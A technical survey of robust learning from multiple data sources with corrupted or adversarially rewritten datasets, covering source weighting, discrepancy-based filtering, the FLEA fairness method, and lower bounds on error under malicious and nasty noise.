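Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products. Each product was a separate task of telling positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier for a product received 100 reference reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the other 956, and was tested on 500 more reviews of the same product. A vector of 25 numbers represented each review.

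| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weighted sources | 0.289 |
| Standardising each source's features, then pooling | 0.298 |
| Reference only | 0.301 |
| Pooling all data | 0.312 |
| Median of the sources' predicted probabilities | 0.325 |
| Logistic regression with a robust loss | 0.353 |

The standard errors were about 0.002, so the differences are real but small. Adding another 95,600 reviews with weights reduced the error by only 1.2 percentage points, and pooling them without weights increased it by 1.1. The sources differed only because people write differently about books and USB drives, not because anyone had tampered with the reviews.

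In the second set of experiments, the researchers corrupted the data themselves. They used Animals with Attributes 2, which contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals, with 85 yes-or-no attributes such as colour and habitat. They split 30,000 of the photographs into 60 groups of 500, kept one as the reference sample, and used the other 59 as sources. They corrupted between 0 and 59 of the sources in one of six ways: giving every photograph the same label, shuffling the labels, shuffling the features, blurring the images, turning 30 per cent of the pixels black or white, or swapping the red and blue channels. They ran each combination of attribute, corruption and number of corrupted sources 100 times.

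There are 510 combinations of attribute and corruption. The table gives the number in which weighting was significantly better than three of the alternatives.

| Alternative | 10 corrupted | 30 corrupted | 50 corrupted | 55 corrupted | 59 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 505 | 487 | 442 | 325 | 0 |
| Pooling all data | 115 | 370 | 468 | 479 | 484 |
| Geometric median of the sources' models | 32 | 338 | 504 | 502 | 497 |

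The median works only while most of the sources are clean. Weighting doesn't need a clean majority, because it uses the reference sample to judge which sources to trust. With only four clean sources out of 59, weighting beat the reference sample alone in 325 cases. With none, it did about as well as the reference sample, which is the best one could expect. Its advantage over pooling depended on the type of corruption. With 20 bad sources, weighting beat pooling on 82 of the 85 attributes when the bad sources gave every photograph the same label, but on only two when they blurred the images.

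In 25,585 comparisons with the seven alternatives, weighting was significantly worse only once. However, a difference counted as significant only if the gap between two averages exceeded the sum of the standard deviations of the individual runs, so many small losses could have counted as ties. The corruptions also followed fixed procedures, and none came from an attacker who knew the method and tried to defeat it.

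All of these were linear models from 2019. The photographs passed through a pretrained neural network first, but only the linear classifier on top of it was trained on the sources. Konstantinov and Lampert left open how large the reference sample has to be. Their method is still cited, for example in *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026), which describes it as particularly relevant.

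### One weight for every example

A contractor may supply 9,000 good messages and 1,000 bad ones, and a single weight for the whole source can't separate them. Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Best-Effort Adaptation*, give each example its own weight q_i. They consider one large source and a smaller labelled sample from the target. For losses between 0 and 1 and fixed weights that sum to 1, with probability at least 1 − δ every model h satisfies

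R_T(h) ≤ Σ q_i·ℓ_i(h) + q̄·disc + 2·Rad_q + √( Σ q_i² )·√( ln(1/δ)/2 ).

Here q̄ is the total weight on source examples, and Rad_q is the Rademacher complexity with the same weights. The term disc is a one-sided discrepancy, the largest amount by which any model's target risk exceeds its source risk. The effective sample size is now 1/Σq_i², which agrees with the earlier formula when all examples from a source have equal weight. Awasthi and his co-authors also prove that some model in H has a target risk that exceeds its weighted loss by q̄·disc, up to sampling error. Any bound that covers every model must therefore include this term.

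Choosing the weights from the data requires a bound that holds for many weightings at once. Awasthi and colleagues prove one for weights near a reference weighting, and suggest a reference that weights the target examples equally and gives the source no weight. The version behind their algorithm has a penalty of six times the sum of the absolute differences between the chosen and reference weights. If the chosen weights sum to 1, this sum is at least 2q̄, because the target loses whatever weight the source gains. The penalty is then at least 12q̄, which exceeds 1 once the source has more than a twelfth of the weight. The bound therefore can't justify relying heavily on the source, and is better treated as a guide to the algorithm than as a guarantee.

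The algorithm, SBEST, replaces the bound's constants with tuning constants and chooses them by cross-validation on target data. It alternates between training the model and adjusting the weights, lowering the weight of examples with a high loss. In a simulation with 1,000 source examples, 100 of them noise, it put most of its weight on the other 900. Using a single weight for the whole source, which can't favor those examples over the noise, performed much worse when there were few target examples.

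SBEST also improved results with neural networks. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, six classes, such as cats and airplanes, served as the source and the other four, such as frogs and ships, as the target. Fine-tuning the whole network on target data alone gave 90.2 per cent accuracy, and SBEST raised this to 92.3. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, the score rose from 65.8 to 68.3.

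In *BEACON*, Zhang, Qi and Yang (2026) applied the idea to training a robot arm. Demonstrations are easier to collect in a simulator than on a real robot, so they combined 500 simulated demonstrations with either 20 from a different simulated setting or 40 from a real robot. They gave each short stretch of a demonstration its own weight. The model was a diffusion policy, a neural network that produces a sequence of movements from camera images. The next table gives average scores over three tasks, where 1 is complete success every time.

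| Training method | Simulation, new textures | Simulation, new textures and camera angle | Real robot | Real robot, new starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target demonstrations only | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Both kinds in a fixed ratio | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Best method that aligns internal features | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| BEACON | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

BEACON's advantage is clearest on the real robot, although each score there comes from only 20 attempts per task. When the researchers tuned a single weight for all the source data, the simulated scores were 0.45 and 0.27. Most of BEACON's advantage over the fixed ratio in the harder simulation therefore came from giving examples different weights.

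BEACON is only loosely connected to the theory, however. Computing a discrepancy over all the policies such a network can represent would require too much computation. Zhang and his co-authors instead measure how far each source example is from its nearest target examples in the network's internal features. They acknowledge that the link between this distance and the labelled discrepancy "remains to be established". The learned weights also violate a condition of the 2023 bound, because the source gets more than half the total weight.

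An ablation on block stacking suggests that the exact distance may not matter much. The default version succeeded in 60 per cent of 100 attempts, and a version whose discrepancy estimate was much closer to the theory succeeded in 58 per cent. Giving every source example the same distance reduced the success rate to 51 per cent, though part of that drop could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues designed their method for honest but mismatched data. Their distance compares the robot's observations, not the demonstrator's actions, so a saboteur who supplied realistic images with harmful movements would have a small distance. Only a high training loss would lower the saboteur's weight.

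### When another source does harm

The product-review classifiers did worse when trained on pooled data than on 100 reviews alone. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found the same kind of harm in hospital records. They trained models on records from 12 American hospitals to predict from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care whether the patient would die. Each hospital supplied 1,500 training cases and 400 test cases. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

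The effect of adding a hospital depended on which one it was and who would use the model. With logistic regression, data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. To predict such effects, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its average score as a distance, much like the estimate of the H-divergence in 2006. For hospital 199, they then compared different additions of the same size:

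| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| With the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture of all the others | 0.842 |
| With the three most distant hospitals | 0.826 |

Adding data from the most distant hospitals quadrupled the training set and made the model worse. The differences are small, though, and at most of these hospitals only an estimated 20 to 40 of the 400 test patients died, which makes the AUC imprecise. Distance was also a weak predictor of the change in AUC from training at one hospital and testing at another. The correlation was −0.30, so distance explained about 9 per cent of the variation. Using a labelled distance, which also takes deaths into account, made almost no difference.

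More flexible models may be less vulnerable. With an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, adding data from even the three most distant hospitals slightly improved predictions for hospital 443. But average performance can improve while predictions get worse for some patients. At hospital 199, adding data from the three closest hospitals raised the logistic regression's AUC but lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients from 0.75 to 0.50. A bound on average loss would not have ruled out this drop, which Shen and colleagues think is probably due to small groups.

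## 2020: learning when an adversary rewrites whole datasets

The weighting method of 2019 needs a clean reference sample, and its guarantee assumes that a dishonest contractor draws his messages independently from some distribution. A company may have no such sample, and a contractor who has read the other archives can compose his own archive message by message. In 2020, Konstantinov and colleagues proved a guarantee that needs neither condition. It requires instead that more than half of the sources stay clean and that all the clean ones come from the same distribution.

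### Two kinds of adversary

The process starts with N clean datasets, each with m independent draws from the distribution the model will face. An adversary who knows this distribution and the training algorithm reads all the datasets and replaces some with anything he likes. The learner then receives N datasets without knowing which ones, or how many, the adversary has replaced. The corrupted fraction α must be below one half, so a majority of the datasets, k = (1 − α)N, stay clean.

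A fixed-set adversary controls particular sources from the start, as hackers would if they had broken into two of the company's ten contractors before any mail arrived. A flexible-set adversary sees all ten clean archives and then picks which two to overwrite, as someone with access to the company's own server could.

An adversary that sees the data before choosing which archives to overwrite has a second way to mislead, because removing some clean archives biases the rest. Suppose a filter has a true error rate of 0.1 and is tested on ten clean archives of 10,000 messages each. Its error rate on one archive typically differs from the true rate by 0.003. If the adversary overwrites the two archives on which the filter does worst, the filter's average error rate on the other eight falls by about 0.001, even though their contents are unchanged. *Robustness and Fairness in Machine Learning*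 (Konstantinov, 2022) relates the fixed-set and flexible-set adversaries to two older models of noise in a single dataset, "malicious" and "nasty" noise.

### Why the discrepancy still works on rewritten data

The examples in an archive rewritten by an adversary aren't drawn from a distribution, so there is no risk for their average losses to approach as the archive grows, and no labelled discrepancy to estimate. But the empirical discrepancy D can be computed from any two lists of examples, and the two-dataset inequality holds however those lists were produced. If D between a rewritten archive and a clean one is small, the rewritten archive is therefore still nearly as safe to train on.

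*FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021), a later paper on the same problem, sets two requirements for a distance that can identify harmful sources. It must be possible to estimate the distance from samples of moderate size, or clean sources will look far apart. A small distance must also guarantee that training on either dataset gives similar results, or harmful sources will look close to clean ones. The empirical discrepancy meets both requirements. Total variation fails the first. Classical two-sample tests, such as Student's t-test, fail the second, because a test that compares means can miss a change that ruins a classifier.

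### The filter and its threshold

Konstantinov and colleagues' learner has three steps.

1. Compute the empirical discrepancy between every pair of sources. Ten sources make 45 pairs.
2. Keep source i if its discrepancy to at least ⌊N/2⌋ of the other sources is no more than a threshold. (⌊N/2⌋ is N/2 rounded down.)
3. Run ERM on all the data from the sources that remain.

The threshold has to be large enough for clean sources to pass. The discrepancy between two clean archives is at most the sum of their values of s, so the threshold is

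s(m, δ/(2N)) + s(m, δ/(2N)),

with one term for each archive. The δ/(2N) arises because the proof divides half of the permitted failure probability δ among the N sources. It saves the other half for a statement about all the clean data together.

With 1,000 filters, ten archives of 10,000 messages each and δ = 0.05, s(m, δ/(2N)) is 0.026 and the threshold is 0.052. The learner would drop the archive of the contractor who labelled all newsletters as spam, because a filter that reproduces his labels has an error rate about 0.3 lower on his archive than on a clean one. A contractor who mislabels only 200 of his 10,000 messages would usually pass, but he can change any filter's average loss over all ten archives by at most 200/100,000, or 0.002.

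The learner never uses α. If all the sources are clean, it most likely keeps all of them and trains on the pooled data.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

For any fixed set of k > N/2 clean sources, Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk of the resulting model is at most

2·s(km, δ/2) + 6α·s(m, δ/(2N)).

In the proof below, s is short for s(m, δ/(2N)).

1. Collect the random events. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, every model's average loss on the km clean examples together is within s(km, δ/2) of its risk. On any single clean source, every model's average loss is within s of its risk, except with probability δ/(2N). By the union bound, all these statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Nothing after this step is random.
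2. Clean sources are close to each other. Given step 1, D between any two of them is at most 2s. A clean source has k − 1 clean companions, which is at least ⌊N/2⌋, so the learner keeps every clean source.
3. Every corrupted source that passes is close to a clean one. It needs ⌊N/2⌋ close companions, and there are fewer than ⌊N/2⌋ other corrupted sources. At least one of its close companions is therefore clean.
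4. Its average losses are nearly right. They differ by at most 2s from those of the clean companion, which are within s of the risk. Every model's average loss on a corrupted source that passes is therefore within 3s of its risk.
5. Average over the sources that remain. Let T be their number. Of these, k are clean and T − k are corrupted, so every model's average loss on the remaining data is within

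 (k/T)·s(km, δ/2) + ((T − k)/T)·3s

 of its risk. Since T is at most N, the corrupted share (T − k)/T is at most α, and the whole expression is at most s(km, δ/2) + 3αs.
6. Apply the mismatched minimisation lemma. ERM on the remaining data has an excess risk of at most twice this margin, which is the bound in the theorem.

As in the two-dataset case, the random events involve only the clean data, so the bound holds simultaneously for every way the adversary could rewrite the other sources.

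Step 5 pools the clean sources into a single sample of km examples. If the proof instead allowed each clean source its own error of s, the bound would be no better than for a single source.

The term 6αs arises because the filter limits how far a corrupted source can move the average. Without a filter, an adversary who rewrites one archive in ten can change a model's average loss by up to 0.1. With the filter, that archive can be off by at most 3s, or 0.078, and since it is a tenth of the data, it can move the average by at most 0.0078. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020), by Jain and Orlitsky, uses the same idea to estimate the probabilities of many sets at once. If the corrupted batches are off by no more than the random variation of a clean batch of n points, which is of order 1/√n, a corrupted fraction β can move the overall average by only about β/√n.

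### How the bound depends on the number and size of sources

For many classes, s shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is then

1/√(km) + α/√m.

The 1/√(km) term is the usual error from learning on all the clean data, and α/√m is the error added by corruption. Adding sources reduces only the first. If one source in ten is corrupt and each has 10,000 messages, the bound for 1,000 filters is 0.031 with ten sources, 0.022 with 100 and 0.020 with 1,000. The last step uses ten times as much data but barely lowers the bound. More messages per source reduce both terms, and the bound goes to zero as m grows, even with a constant fraction of corrupted sources, so every class with uniform convergence is learnable in this setting.

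Research on distributed training, where several machines compute updates to one model and some may send arbitrary updates, had found similar rates. Konstantinov and colleagues cite two algorithms, by Yin and co-authors and by Alistarh and co-authors, whose errors are of order 1/√(km) + α/√m + 1/m. Although these algorithms are practical training methods, their guarantees rely on technical assumptions, such as a smooth, convex loss. Theorem 1 requires only uniform convergence, but it does not account for the computation required.

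That amount of computation is a serious obstacle, because the proof needs exact discrepancies. An approximate search can underestimate them. Clean sources would still pass, but harmful ones might too, so step 4 would fail.

### What the flexible-set adversary adds

Against a flexible-set adversary, step 1 no longer works as it stands. It applies uniform convergence to the km clean examples, but the adversary has looked at the data before deciding which examples those will be. Konstantinov and colleagues therefore require the statement to hold for every set of k sources that he could leave alone. There are C(N, k) such sets, the number of ways to choose k sources from N, so the union bound replaces s(km, δ/2) with

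s(km, δ/(2·C(N, k))).

The rest of the proof is the same. With ten sources, two corrupted, there are 45 sets, and because s depends on the logarithm of this number, the bound rises only from 0.048 to 0.051.

The change matters more when there are many sources. For a fixed α, the logarithm of C(N, k) and the number of clean examples both grow in proportion to N. Their ratio therefore stays constant, leaving an extra error that more sources can't reduce. Konstantinov and colleagues bound this error by a term of order α^(1/4)/√m, compared with α/√m for the fixed-set adversary. With α = 0.0001, α^(1/4) is 0.1, a thousand times larger than α. They suspected that the fourth root came from their method of proof.

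A short argument shows that they were right, at least for rates that don't depend on the data. Before the attack all N datasets are clean. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's average loss is therefore within s(Nm, δ/2) of its risk on all the data together, and within s on each dataset separately. The total loss on the sources that the adversary leaves alone is the total on all N minus the total on those he overwrites. Whichever sources he picks, the average on the rest is thus within

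( s(Nm, δ/2) + αs ) / (1 − α)

of the risk, and no union bound over sets is necessary. Steps 2 to 6 then give a bound of 2·s(Nm, δ/2) + 8αs, in which the cost of corruption is again proportional to α. For ten sources this is slightly worse than the published bound (0.036 instead of 0.033 with one corrupted source), because 8α replaces 6α. It is better when there are many sources and few of them are corrupt.

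### Do honest parties gain by sharing?

Suppose the ten archives belong to ten companies that all want the same filter. Konstantinov and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that every honest company can do better by sharing data than by using only its own, even if some of the others are malicious. They argue that 1/√(km) + α/√m is much smaller than 1/√m when α is reasonably small.

That comparison leaves out the constants. The next table includes them, for 1,000 filters, ten archives of 10,000 messages each, and δ = 0.05. A company that trains on its own archive has a guarantee of 2·s(m, δ) = 0.046.

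| Corrupted archives | Fixed-set bound | Flexible-set bound | Fixed-set bound with a tighter step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.074 |

If every company is honest, sharing cuts the upper bound on excess risk by two thirds. With one malicious company, the reduction is about a third. With two, the published bound is slightly higher than the bound for training alone, and with four it is nearly twice as high.

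The last column shows how sensitive the result for two malicious companies is to details of the proof. Step 5 replaces the factor k/T with 1 at the end. Keeping it gives 2(1 − α)·s(km, δ/2) + 6αs, because the worst case is when every corrupted source passes. The bound for two malicious companies then falls to 0.045, just below 0.046.

More companies would help only up to a point, because even with unlimited clean data, 6αs is smaller than 2·s(m, δ) only if α is below about one third, and the logarithms reduce this limit further. With 100 companies, the published bound favours sharing as long as no more than 23 are malicious, although the theorem allows up to 49.

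These figures are upper bounds. A company that trains alone may do much better than 0.046, and training on the filtered data may do much better than 0.048, so the table can't show that sharing hurts when two companies are malicious. The paper's claim is sound for a small corrupted fraction, but "some" participants should not be read as "any minority".

Unlike the learner in Theorem 1, an honest company also knows that its own archive is clean, so it could keep every archive that lies within 2s of its own instead of counting neighbours. Steps 4 to 6 would still work with its own archive as the clean companion, and the same bound would hold even if most of the other companies were malicious. The company's archive would play the role of the 2019 reference sample, now with a guarantee against data that an adversary wrote by hand. But the bound would still be worse than the bound for training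 alone once the corrupted fraction passed about a third.

### When the adversary can influence the threshold

Rademacher complexity depends on the data, and some of the data now come from the adversary. For losses between 0 and 1, Corollary 2 of the 2020 paper bounds the excess risk against a fixed-set adversary by

4·Rad_G + 6·√( ln(4/δ) / (2km) ) + α·( 12·max Rad_i + 18·√( ln(4N/δ) / (2m) ) ).

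Rad_G is the Rademacher complexity of the losses on all the clean data, and Rad_i is the same quantity for source i. For losses up to M, Konstantinov multiplies both square-root terms by M. The maximum covers all N sources, including those the adversary rewrote.

The attacker can therefore loosen the filter for his own archive. If the models are linear with weights of bounded length, for example, Rademacher complexity can grow with the size of the features. By sending messages with extreme feature values, he raises Rad_i for his archive and the threshold for every pair that includes it. The theorem still holds because the bound rises with the threshold, but the guarantee is weaker than it would be with the clean data alone.

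There are limits to this attack. The paper's definition of uniform convergence requires the rate to go to zero for every sequence of datasets, however they arose, so the learner still succeeds once the sources are large enough. The company can also avoid the problem by using a rate based on the VC dimension d. The cost of corruption is then

α·( 6C√(d/m) + 6·√( 2·ln(4N/δ) / m ) ),

and no choice of messages affects it. Extreme messages may also give the attacker away, because clean archives of the same size have nearly equal Rademacher complexities.

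### FLEA: protecting fairness as well as accuracy

The 2020 paper has no experiments. Even when the discrepancies are accurate, its filter has a practical weakness because it assumes that honest sources have identical distributions. The hospitals in Shen and colleagues' study had different distributions, and ten real contractors would too. As the archives grow, the threshold shrinks towards zero while the differences between honest sources remain, so with enough data the filter could reject every source.

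FLEA, short for "Fair Learning against Adversaries", addresses this weakness and adds a second goal. Iofinova and colleagues wanted the trained classifier to satisfy demographic parity, which means that it gives positive decisions equally often to two groups, such as women and men. Write Γ(h) for the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions under classifier h. FLEA measures three distances between two datasets:

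- the empirical discrepancy;
- the disparity, sup over h in H of |Γ₁(h) − Γ₂(h)|, which is the largest difference in measured unfairness for any classifier;
- the disbalance, which is the difference in the share of people who belong to a given group.

The discrepancy alone may not reveal attacks on fairness. Suppose one group makes up 5 per cent of a dataset of loan applications. An adversary who rewrites all of that group's records changes any classifier's average loss by at most 0.05, but could change the group's approval rate from 0 to 1, and so change Γ by 1. If the classifier doesn't use group membership as a feature, the adversary could also swap the group labels without affecting the discrepancy.

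The disbalance is necessary because FLEA merges the datasets it keeps. Suppose a classifier approves 20 per cent of each group in one dataset and 60 per cent of each group in another, so it looks fair on both. If the datasets are the same size, but group A makes up 90 per cent of the first and 10 per cent of the second, the classifier approves 24 per cent of group A and 56 per cent of group B in the merged data.

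To estimate the disparity, Iofinova and colleagues use a variant of the label-flipping method. They train a classifier to predict each example's group on one dataset and the opposite group on the other, weighting the groups equally. A classifier that succeeds is as unfair as possible in one direction on the first dataset and in the opposite direction on the second.

FLEA adds the three distances and replaces the fixed threshold with a ranking. With five sources, it scores each one by the distance to its second-nearest neighbour and keeps the three with the lowest scores. If at most two sources are harmful, a harmful source's two nearest neighbours include at least one clean source, so its score is at least its distance to the nearest clean source. In general, FLEA keeps just over half of the sources, so it never rejects everything, but it discards almost half of the data even when all of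 it is clean.

The guarantee allows each clean source's distribution to be up to η from the target in total variation, both overall and within each group. Two clean sources can then differ by up to 2η in discrepancy, 4η in disparity and 2η in disbalance, plus sampling error. These add up to 8η, and the clean source can itself be η from the target, so every classifier's average loss on the kept data is within 9η of its risk, plus a sampling term of order √(d/m), up to logarithms. The same reasoning gave 2s + s = 3s in Theorem 1. Iofinova and colleagues believe that some error of order η is unavoidable, because even without an attacker the clean data come from slightly wrong distributions.

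The sampling term doesn't shrink with the number of sources, so this theorem doesn't show any gain from sharing. Its constants are also very large. The bound on the error in average loss falls below 1 only when each source has about 18 million examples, assuming η = 0, five sources, a class of VC dimension 13, δ = 0.05 and 30 per cent of people in the smaller group.

### How FLEA and the 2020 filter performed

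The experiments used far less data. Iofinova and colleagues took four standard datasets, on income (Adult), repeat offending (COMPAS), drug use and credit risk. They split each into five sources and corrupted two. A fifth dataset, from the 2018 US census, had 51 sources, each with records from one state. These sources differed naturally, and the researchers corrupted between 5 and 25 of them. They tried eleven adversaries. One changed nothing, and the others made changes such as flipping labels, flipping recorded gender or overwriting one with the other.

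The next table gives the worst accuracy and the worst fairness over all eleven, both in per cent. A fairness of 100 means equal rates of positive decisions for women and men. All the methods in the table trained linear classifiers with a penalty for unfairness. The "oracle" trained only on the sources the adversary could not alter.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Drug use | Credit risk | Census, 20 corrupted | Census, 25 corrupted |
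|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling all data | 66.2 / 77.6 | 63.1 / 78.9 | 60.0 / 72.3 | 58.0 / 78.7 | 71.2 / 73.4 | 58.2 / 73.9 |
| 2020 filter | 69.3 / 77.6 | 63.1 / 78.9 | 60.0 / 72.3 | 58.0 / 78.7 | 71.2 / 73.4 | 58.2 / 73.9 |
| Majority vote of one classifier per source | 69.9 / 90.9 | 64.9 / 87.1 | 61.0 / 66.8 | 61.9 / 62.3 | 71.9 / 81.7 | 65.8 / 60.4 |
| FLEA | 70.2 / 97.9 | 65.9 / 94.5 | 64.3 / 92.6 | 65.9 / 93.4 | 75.3 / 99.4 | 74.0 / 94.2 |
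| Oracle | 70.3 / 98.2 | 66.2 / 96.2 | 64.4 / 93.6 | 67.3 / 94.4 | 75.3 / 99.7 | 75.1 / 99.6 |

FLEA came close to the oracle nearly everywhere. Its fairness was furthest below the oracle's when 25 of the 51 census sources were corrupted, one short of a majority. The 2020 filter gave the same results as pooling on every dataset in the table except Adult, where it improved accuracy but not fairness.

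The cause was its threshold. Iofinova and colleagues set it to

√( (8d·ln(2em/d) + 8·ln(8N/δ)) / m ),

which follows from the VC dimension. The drug-use data have 12 features and about 300 training examples per source, so the threshold is above 1.3. Since the discrepancy can't exceed 1, the filter can't remove anything.

The discrepancy worked well on its own. In one test, the researchers kept FLEA's ranking but computed it from the discrepancy alone. On the drug-use data, this gave an accuracy of 64.3 per cent, almost the same as the oracle's, and a fairness of 86.4. Accuracy fell to 52.1 per cent when they used the disparity and disbalance without the discrepancy, and was 52.9 per cent with randomly chosen sources. The other datasets showed a similar pattern. The discrepancy could therefore be used to identify the sources that harmed accuracy even with a few hundred examples from each,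 far too few for the theory to guarantee this. Adding the disparity mainly improved fairness, while the disbalance made almost no difference on real data.

FLEA is practical for a few dozen sources but not for thousands, because it trains two classifiers for every pair of sources, which comes to 2,550 classifiers for the census data. More flexible models would need more computation and larger sources. As a compromise, Iofinova and colleagues used FLEA with linear classifiers to select the sources, then trained boosted decision trees on the selected data. The guarantee doesn't cover this, because the distances don't account for most of the models that the trees can represent. On Adult, the results were still close to the oracle's, with an accuracy of 77.9 per cent against 78.5 and a fairness of 92.1 against 93.3. The gap was larger on the much smaller credit-risk dataset, where accuracy was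 64.5 against 69.0 and fairness was 84.4 against 92.8.

All eleven adversaries followed fixed procedures. None of them measured the distances between the clean sources and then changed its data just enough to rank among the closest half, as the adversary in the theorem could.

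## 1993 to 2026: what no learner can guarantee when sources are corrupted

With the 2020 filter, the harm from corruption shrinks as the sources get larger, even if one source in five stays corrupt. But for a single corrupted dataset, older theorems put a lower bound on the error that holds however much data the learner collects.

### Error floors for a single dataset

In 1985, Valiant proposed a model now called malicious noise, in which each example is clean with probability 1 − α and is otherwise chosen freely by an adversary. In 1993, Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε unless α is below ε/(1 + ε). Equivalently, any error rate it guarantees must exceed α/(1 − α). They give the rule of thumb that 90 per cent accuracy requires data with less than about 10 per cent errors. Random mistakes are much less harmful.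 Angluin and Laird had shown that, for some classes, a learner can tolerate random label flips at any rate below one half.

Two messages are enough to prove the lower bound on error. (Kearns and Li use four points, because their learner requests positive and negative examples separately.) All filters in H agree about the common message. The rare message has probability p, and H contains one filter that calls it spam and one that doesn't. One of these two filters is right about all mail. Whenever the adversary can supply an example, he sends the rare message with the wrong label. The learner then receives the rare message with the right label at a rate of (1 − α)p and with the wrong label at a rate of α. If p = α/(1 − α), these rates are equal, and the data look the same whether the rare message is spam or not. Whichever label the learner chooses, its error rate is p in one of the two cases,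 which is about 0.11 for α = 0.1.

In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) let the adversary read the whole sample and then choose about αm examples to change. This raises the floor to 2α. If the rare message has probability 2α, the adversary can reverse the label on half of its copies. The labels are again evenly split, but each change now counts twice because it removes a right label and adds a wrong one.

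ERM reaches this lower bound because, by the two-dataset inequality, changing a fraction α of the examples raises its error by at most 2α plus sampling error. So for a single dataset, no learner that returns an ordinary classifier can improve on the discrepancy bound by more than the sampling error.

A learner that may return a randomised classifier can do better, for example by calling the rare message spam half the time. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* establishes the best possible error for such learners. For malicious noise it is half the old floor, α/(2(1 − α)). For nasty noise it is 3α/2 if the learner must work for every distribution of inputs, and α if it knows the distribution. The paper also describes an earlier result from *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which converts any learner with error τ under malicious noise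 into one with error of about τ(1 − α) + α under nasty noise. Substituting the improved malicious floor for τ gives 3α/2, which is already the best possible error for a learner that must work for every distribution. Ordinary classifiers can match randomised ones when no single input is common enough to keep reappearing in the data. All these floors are still roughly proportional to α, and more data doesn't lower them.

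### Pooling the sources brings the floor back

Theorem 2 of Konstantinov and colleagues shows that a learner that merges ten archives and ignores where each message came from is no better off against an adversary who controls only two of them than against one who can corrupt a fifth of all the messages. The following version of their proof uses the same two messages.

1. Give the rare message probability p = α/(2(1 − α)). The clean sources contain (1 − α)Nm messages in total, so on average αNm/2 of them are copies of the rare message.
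2. The adversary has αNm messages of his own, which is twice that average. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative reaches twice its average with probability at most one half. With probability at least one half, the adversary therefore has enough messages to match every clean copy.
3. He adds one wrongly labelled copy for each clean copy, then fills his remaining space with correctly labelled common messages.
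4. The merged data are now the same whether the rare message is spam or not. The learner returns the same filter in both worlds, and that filter is wrong about the rare message in one of them.
5. In at least one world, the learner is therefore wrong at least half the time when step 2 succeeds. Its error rate is then p or more with probability at least 1/4.

The published theorem has weaker constants, giving an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability above 1/20. It is also stated for any number of corrupted sources, which can't be right, because that error would exceed 1 for α above 8/9. The proof needs α to be at most 2/3, which includes every case in which most sources are clean. With plenty of data, p can approach α/(1 − α), the lower bound of Kearns and Li.

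With ten archives of 10,000 messages each, two of them corrupt, p is 0.125, and the eight clean archives contain about 10,000 copies of the rare message, all marked spam. The adversary adds the same number of copies marked not spam. No training procedure can recover the right label from the merged data.

When the archives are kept separate, the learner can see that eight mark the message as spam and two mark it as not spam. If the adversary splits his copies evenly, they make up half of each of his archives. The correct filter then has an error rate of 0 on the clean archives and 0.5 on the corrupt ones, far above the 2020 filter's threshold of 0.052. Knowing which archive each example came from therefore makes learning possible.

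### A cost that more sources can't remove

Some harm remains even with separate sources. In Theorem 3 of the 2020 paper, the rare message is so uncommon that most clean sources never contain it.

Let its probability be α/(2m). Among all Nm clean messages drawn before the attack, there are on average αN/2 copies, so with probability at least one half no more than αN sources contain one. The adversary controls αN sources. For each clean source that contains the rare message, he makes an exact copy and reverses the label on that message alone. He fills any sources he has left with common messages. Every source that calls the rare message spam now has a twin that calls it not spam, and all the other sources are silent on the matter. The collection is the same in both worlds, so in one of them the learner's error rate is at least α/(2m) with probability at least 1/4. (The published constants are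 again weaker, with α/(8m) and 1/20.)

The floor does not depend on the number of sources N when the adversary controls a fixed fraction α of them. With ten times as many archives, ten times as many contain the rare message, but the adversary also controls ten times as many. If the adversary instead controls a fixed number of archives c, then α = c/N and the floor is c/(2Nm), which falls as N grows, as quickly as the error would without an adversary.

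For α = 0.1 and 10,000 messages per source, the floor is only 0.000005. It matters more when each source contributes few messages. If a million phones each contribute ten messages and a tenth of the phones are corrupt, the floor is 0.005, and adding another million phones won't lower it. With one message per phone, the floor is α/2, which is of the same order as the floors for a single dataset because a source with one example has no other examples that could show whether it is corrupt.

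For classes of VC dimension d ≥ 2, Konstantinov and colleagues combine this result with the ordinary limit on learning from Nm noisy examples. With probability above 1/64, the excess risk exceeds

√( d/(1280·N·m) ) + α/(16m).

The first term tends to zero as sources join, and the second stays.

### Closing the gap between α/m and α/√m

The upper bound for the 2020 filter has a corruption term of order α/√m, while Theorem 3 gives α/m. At 10,000 messages per source, these differ by a factor of 100. Most of the gap arises because the two results cover different problems. Theorem 3 assumes that some filter is perfect and every clean label is right, while the upper bound also allows noisy labels.

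With noisy labels, the adversary can hide its changes in the random variation between clean sources. For simplicity, suppose all the mail consists of one message, which users mark as spam with probability ½ + γ in one world and ½ − γ in another. A filter that predicts the less likely label has an excess risk of 2γ. An archive of m messages has on average 2γm more spam labels in the first world than in the second, but the number typically varies by about √m/2 from one archive to the next. If γ is much smaller than 1/√m, a single archive provides very little information about which world it came from.

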